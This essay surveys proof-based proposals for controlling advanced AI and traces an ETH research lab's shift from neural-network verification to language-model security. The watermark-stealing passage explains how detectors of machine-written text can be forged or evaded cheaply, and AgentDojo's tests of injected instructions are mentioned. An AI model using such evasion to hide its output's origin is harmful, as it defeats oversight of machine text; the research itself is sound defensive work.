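Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that formal proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. Even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People could therefore have a powerful but untrusted AI write programs and proofs, and run only the programs whose proofs a simple checker accepts. If a neural network has learned something useful, other AI systems could extract it as ordinary code and verify the code instead of the network.

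*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader framework with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can include uncertainty, and the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

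In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a proof covers only a mathematical model, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. For instance, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects in the human body, and the models and data are not nearly good enough. He doubts that AI will remove these limits soon. A user also cannot confirm from a proof alone that the machine in front of them matches its description, so someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

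Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on simplified models with safety margins, and that a cautious specification may avoid the hardest predictions. For example, a DNA synthesiser could accept only sequences on an approved list, a rule that requires no model of the body. Dickson's objection is stronger for a general assistant, because such a list would exclude most of what makes the assistant useful. The VNN-COMP drone benchmark, with its learned model of the drone's physics, has the same difficulty on a small scale.

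Little of this debate concerns abstract interpretation. Dickson's objection would apply even if a perfect verifier for neural networks existed. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan largely avoids analysing a network's weights, so loose bounds on attention are not an objection to it. The plan depends on extracting code from networks. The work on C-RASP and on finding the largest number is still far from doing this for a language model.

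Abstract interpretation could serve as the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework if the system to be verified is a neural network. It already works for a small controller with a few physical inputs, such as an ACAS Xu network, but the results on GPT-2 suggest that it is not ready for language models.

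## Why did the SRI Lab turn from verifiers to language models?

The SRI Lab's web pages record the change but do not explain it. Judging from what its members published and what they did next, the most likely reason is that the lab wanted to keep working on the reliability of widely used AI systems, and these had become too large to verify.

### The publication record

The counts below come from dblp's *Martin T. Vechev*, the entry for the lab's head in a public bibliography of computer science. They include conference and journal papers but not preprints. Each paper counts once, in its year of publication, and the sorting follows the titles:

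- "Verification" means proofs about neural networks, including randomized smoothing and the theory of relaxations.
- "Certified training" includes both new methods and studies of existing ones.
- "Language models" means building, controlling, attacking or testing these models, including models that write code.

Fairness guarantees and proofs about other kinds of model count only towards the total.

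| Year | All papers | Verification | Certified training | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2024 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 2025 | 17 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

Papers on verification and certified training peaked at a combined eight a year in 2021 and 2022, then fell to two in 2024. Language-model papers rose from one in 2022 to 14 in 2024. Total output grew by only four papers over the same period, so the new topic mostly replaced older ones.

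A few borderline papers could move between columns, but too few to change the overall pattern. The 2025 row is probably incomplete, since it has no papers from NeurIPS, a large December conference where seven of the 2024 papers appeared. The list also leaves out papers that lab members wrote without Vechev.

The change appears slightly earlier in preprints. The 2023 preprints include five on language models and four on certified training or relaxations. Of the 25 from 2025, about 20 are about language models and one is about certification.

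dblp has no entries for 2026 yet. On its home page, the SRI Lab reports eight papers at the ICLR conference in April 2026. Three of the four recent publications it lists there are about language models: a benchmark for the security of generated code, a method for finding questions that elicit biased answers, and a test of whether models go along with false mathematical claims. The lab now describes its field as trustworthy machine learning "with emphasis on large language models", and robustness certification comes near the end of its list of topics.

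ERAN appears to be dormant, although its README had no notice that maintenance had ended as of April 2024. The newest paper listed there was PRIMA, from January 2022. The README's installation guide still used the Gurobi 9.1 solver and gave TensorFlow 1.11, from 2018, as the oldest supported version. MN-BaB was the lab's last competition entry, in 2022, and its developers later adapted that entry to certify networks trained with SABR.

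### Three papers that mark the turn

The first is *Prompting Is Programming* (2023) by Luca Beurer-Kellner, Marc Fischer and Vechev, which introduced LMQL, a query language for language models. An LMQL program mixes prompt text with ordinary code and constraints on the answer, for example that it must be one of three options. LMQL enforces these constraints as the model generates the answer, a method called constrained decoding. On several tasks, LMQL cut the cost of using paid models by 26% to 85% with similar or better accuracy. The preprint dates from December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the work must have begun before the boom that followed.

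In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues tested whether language models can infer personal details that a writer never states. For example, a comment about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common. The researchers gave the models real Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model was right on its first guess about 85% of the time, and needed a small fraction of the time and money that human investigators did.

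*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), by Nikola Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, attacks a method for recognizing machine-written text. In a common type of watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green", and the model slightly favours those. If half of the vocabulary is green at each step, a person's text of 200 tokens would have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A text with 140 would be almost six standard deviations above that, so a detector would attribute it to the model.

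An attacker without the key can query the model many times and note which tokens appear more often than in ordinary text. These tokens are probably green. The attacker can then write text full of green tokens, which the detector wrongly attributes to the model, or replace the green tokens in the model's own text to hide its origin. Jovanović and colleagues did both for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80%.

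The lab later tested SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that the lab describes as the first deployed at large scale. In a blog summary, the lab reports that outsiders can easily detect the watermark by querying the model. SynthID-Text is harder to forge than other leading watermarks, and forgery attempts leave traces, but it is also easier to remove, even for unsophisticated attackers.

Judging by their titles, about 17 of the 26 language-model papers from 2024 and 2025 attack or test models, or examine how to test them. Most of the others control a model's output or improve its training. Unlike AI2 and its successors, attacks and benchmarks cannot prove a property for a whole set of inputs, but many need only the model's answers, so they work even when its weights are secret.

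Some of the lab's newer work still offers guarantees. *Ward* (2025), for example, helps the owner of a document collection find out whether someone else's language-model system is using it. The owner publishes watermarked versions of the documents, then looks for traces of the watermark in the system's answers. The method puts a statistical limit on the chance of a false accusation.

### What continued

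The lab has largely stopped building verifiers, but it still works on certified training and theory. The last papers on its list that present verifiers for particular kinds of network are from 2023. They cover two unusual designs: networks defined by differential equations and networks that repeat a calculation until the result stops changing.

CTBench and the study of Gaussian loss smoothing both appeared in 2025. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, by Chenhao Sun, Yuhao Mao and colleagues, appeared the same year. It criticizes a common score for smoothed classifiers, the average certified radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero.

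Sun and colleagues proved that a useless classifier can reach any average certified radius. For example, a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same class is right on 10% of the images, and its vote is always unanimous. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the certified radius on the images it gets right is about 3.8 times the noise level σ, so the average over all images is about 0.38σ. Setting σ to 10 raises that average to 3.8.

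This remaining work depends on very few people. Mao is an author of all five papers on verification or certified training from 2024 and 2025, and of a December 2025 preprint on randomized smoothing.

The SRI Lab still teaches certification. Its 2023 course had four lectures on certification and certified training, and one at the end on language models. The 2025 course again had four lectures on certification and related methods, including DeepPoly and branch and bound, but it also had four on language models and no longer included the two on fairness.

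Ideas from program analysis have also carried over to language models. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), by Niels Mündler, Jingxuan He and colleagues, restricts a model to code that passes a type checker. Like an abstract domain, a type describes a set of possible values, such as all numbers or all strings, without the program having to run.

The difficulty is that the model writes from left to right, and an unfinished expression may have the wrong type but still be fixable. Suppose s is a string and the model has written the following TypeScript code:

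`let n: number = s`

Ending the statement here would be an error, because n must be a number. But the model can continue with `.length`, which gives the number of characters in s, or with `.toUpperCase()`, which returns another string, and then `.length`. At each step, the method searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required one, and blocks any token that leaves no such chain. Mündler and colleagues report that this more than halved compilation errors and produced more programs that worked correctly. As with other constrained decoding, the program can still be wrong.

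### Where the verifiers' authors went

SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* gives the later positions of former members:

- Gagandeep Singh became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. His group there, the FOCAL Lab, is the one behind the statistical certificates for language models. It released a framework for certifying bias in their answers in May 2024, according to Adams (2024), in *Keeping chatbots free of biases*.
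- Mark Niklas Müller, who worked on PRIMA, MN-BaB and SABR, co-founded LogicStar, which develops AI agents for programming.
- Mislav Balunović, who worked on DeepG and COLT, co-founded Invariant Labs, a company for the security of AI agents that another firm has since acquired.
- Petar Tsankov, a co-author of AI2, founded LatticeFlow with Pavol Bielik, another former doctoral student. LatticeFlow states that its original goal was a platform to help companies build AI models that work reliably in practice.
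- Matthew Mirman, the main author of DiffAI, founded anarchy.ai.
- Timon Gehr and Maximilian Baader stayed at the lab as researchers.

Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer worked with researchers outside the lab on AgentDojo, which ML Anthology lists as a 2024 NeurIPS paper. AgentDojo tests whether AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read.

### Possible reasons

Departures seem to have been at most a small part of the cause, since dblp shows that many of the researchers who stayed also changed topic. Jovanović was first author of both the study of the certified-training paradox and the watermark attack. Balunović worked on COLT and then on the inference of personal attributes, and Fischer worked on SABR and then on LMQL. Singh, the main author of DeepZ and DeepPoly, last appears as Vechev's co-author in 2022, just before the number of verification papers fell,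 but the lab built MN-BaB without him.

α,β-CROWN beat ERAN in 2021 and MN-BaB in 2022, and the LMQL preprint followed a few months after the second loss. The results and dates are documented, but a causal link is not. Competition could explain why the lab stopped building verifiers but continued certified training, which can use anyone's verifier. It does not explain why the lab chose language models next.

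Funding is one possible reason for the turn. Vechev founded INSAIT, the institute in Sofia. According to his LogicStar profile, he raised more than $280 million for it. His 2024 publications include a report on BgGPT, INSAIT's language model for Bulgarian. He therefore had resources for language-model research outside Zurich, but that does not show that money determined what the lab studied, and the lab's six spin-offs cover fields as different as smart contracts and computer networks.

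Vechev had worked on language models before he worked on neural network verification. He published *Code Completion with Statistical Language Models* with Veselin Raychev and Eran Yahav in 2014, and a paper on character-level language modelling followed in 2017. Raychev later co-founded DeepCode, an AI tool for programmers. The lab's research on language models for code was therefore partly a return to earlier work. This background is documented, but it does not explain why the lab turned to language models when it did, or why it also worked on privacy and watermarks.

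The lab may have turned to language models because its Safe AI project aimed to build safe and robust AI systems, and by 2023 the AI systems that most people used were language models. Even the methods of 2026 can verify only narrow properties of GPT-2, so a group that wanted to find failures in current systems had to attack and test them. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the timing, the fact that the same researchers changed topic, and the continued focus on security and reliability. The change was not inevitable, since the α,β-CROWN team kept improving its verifier over the same years.
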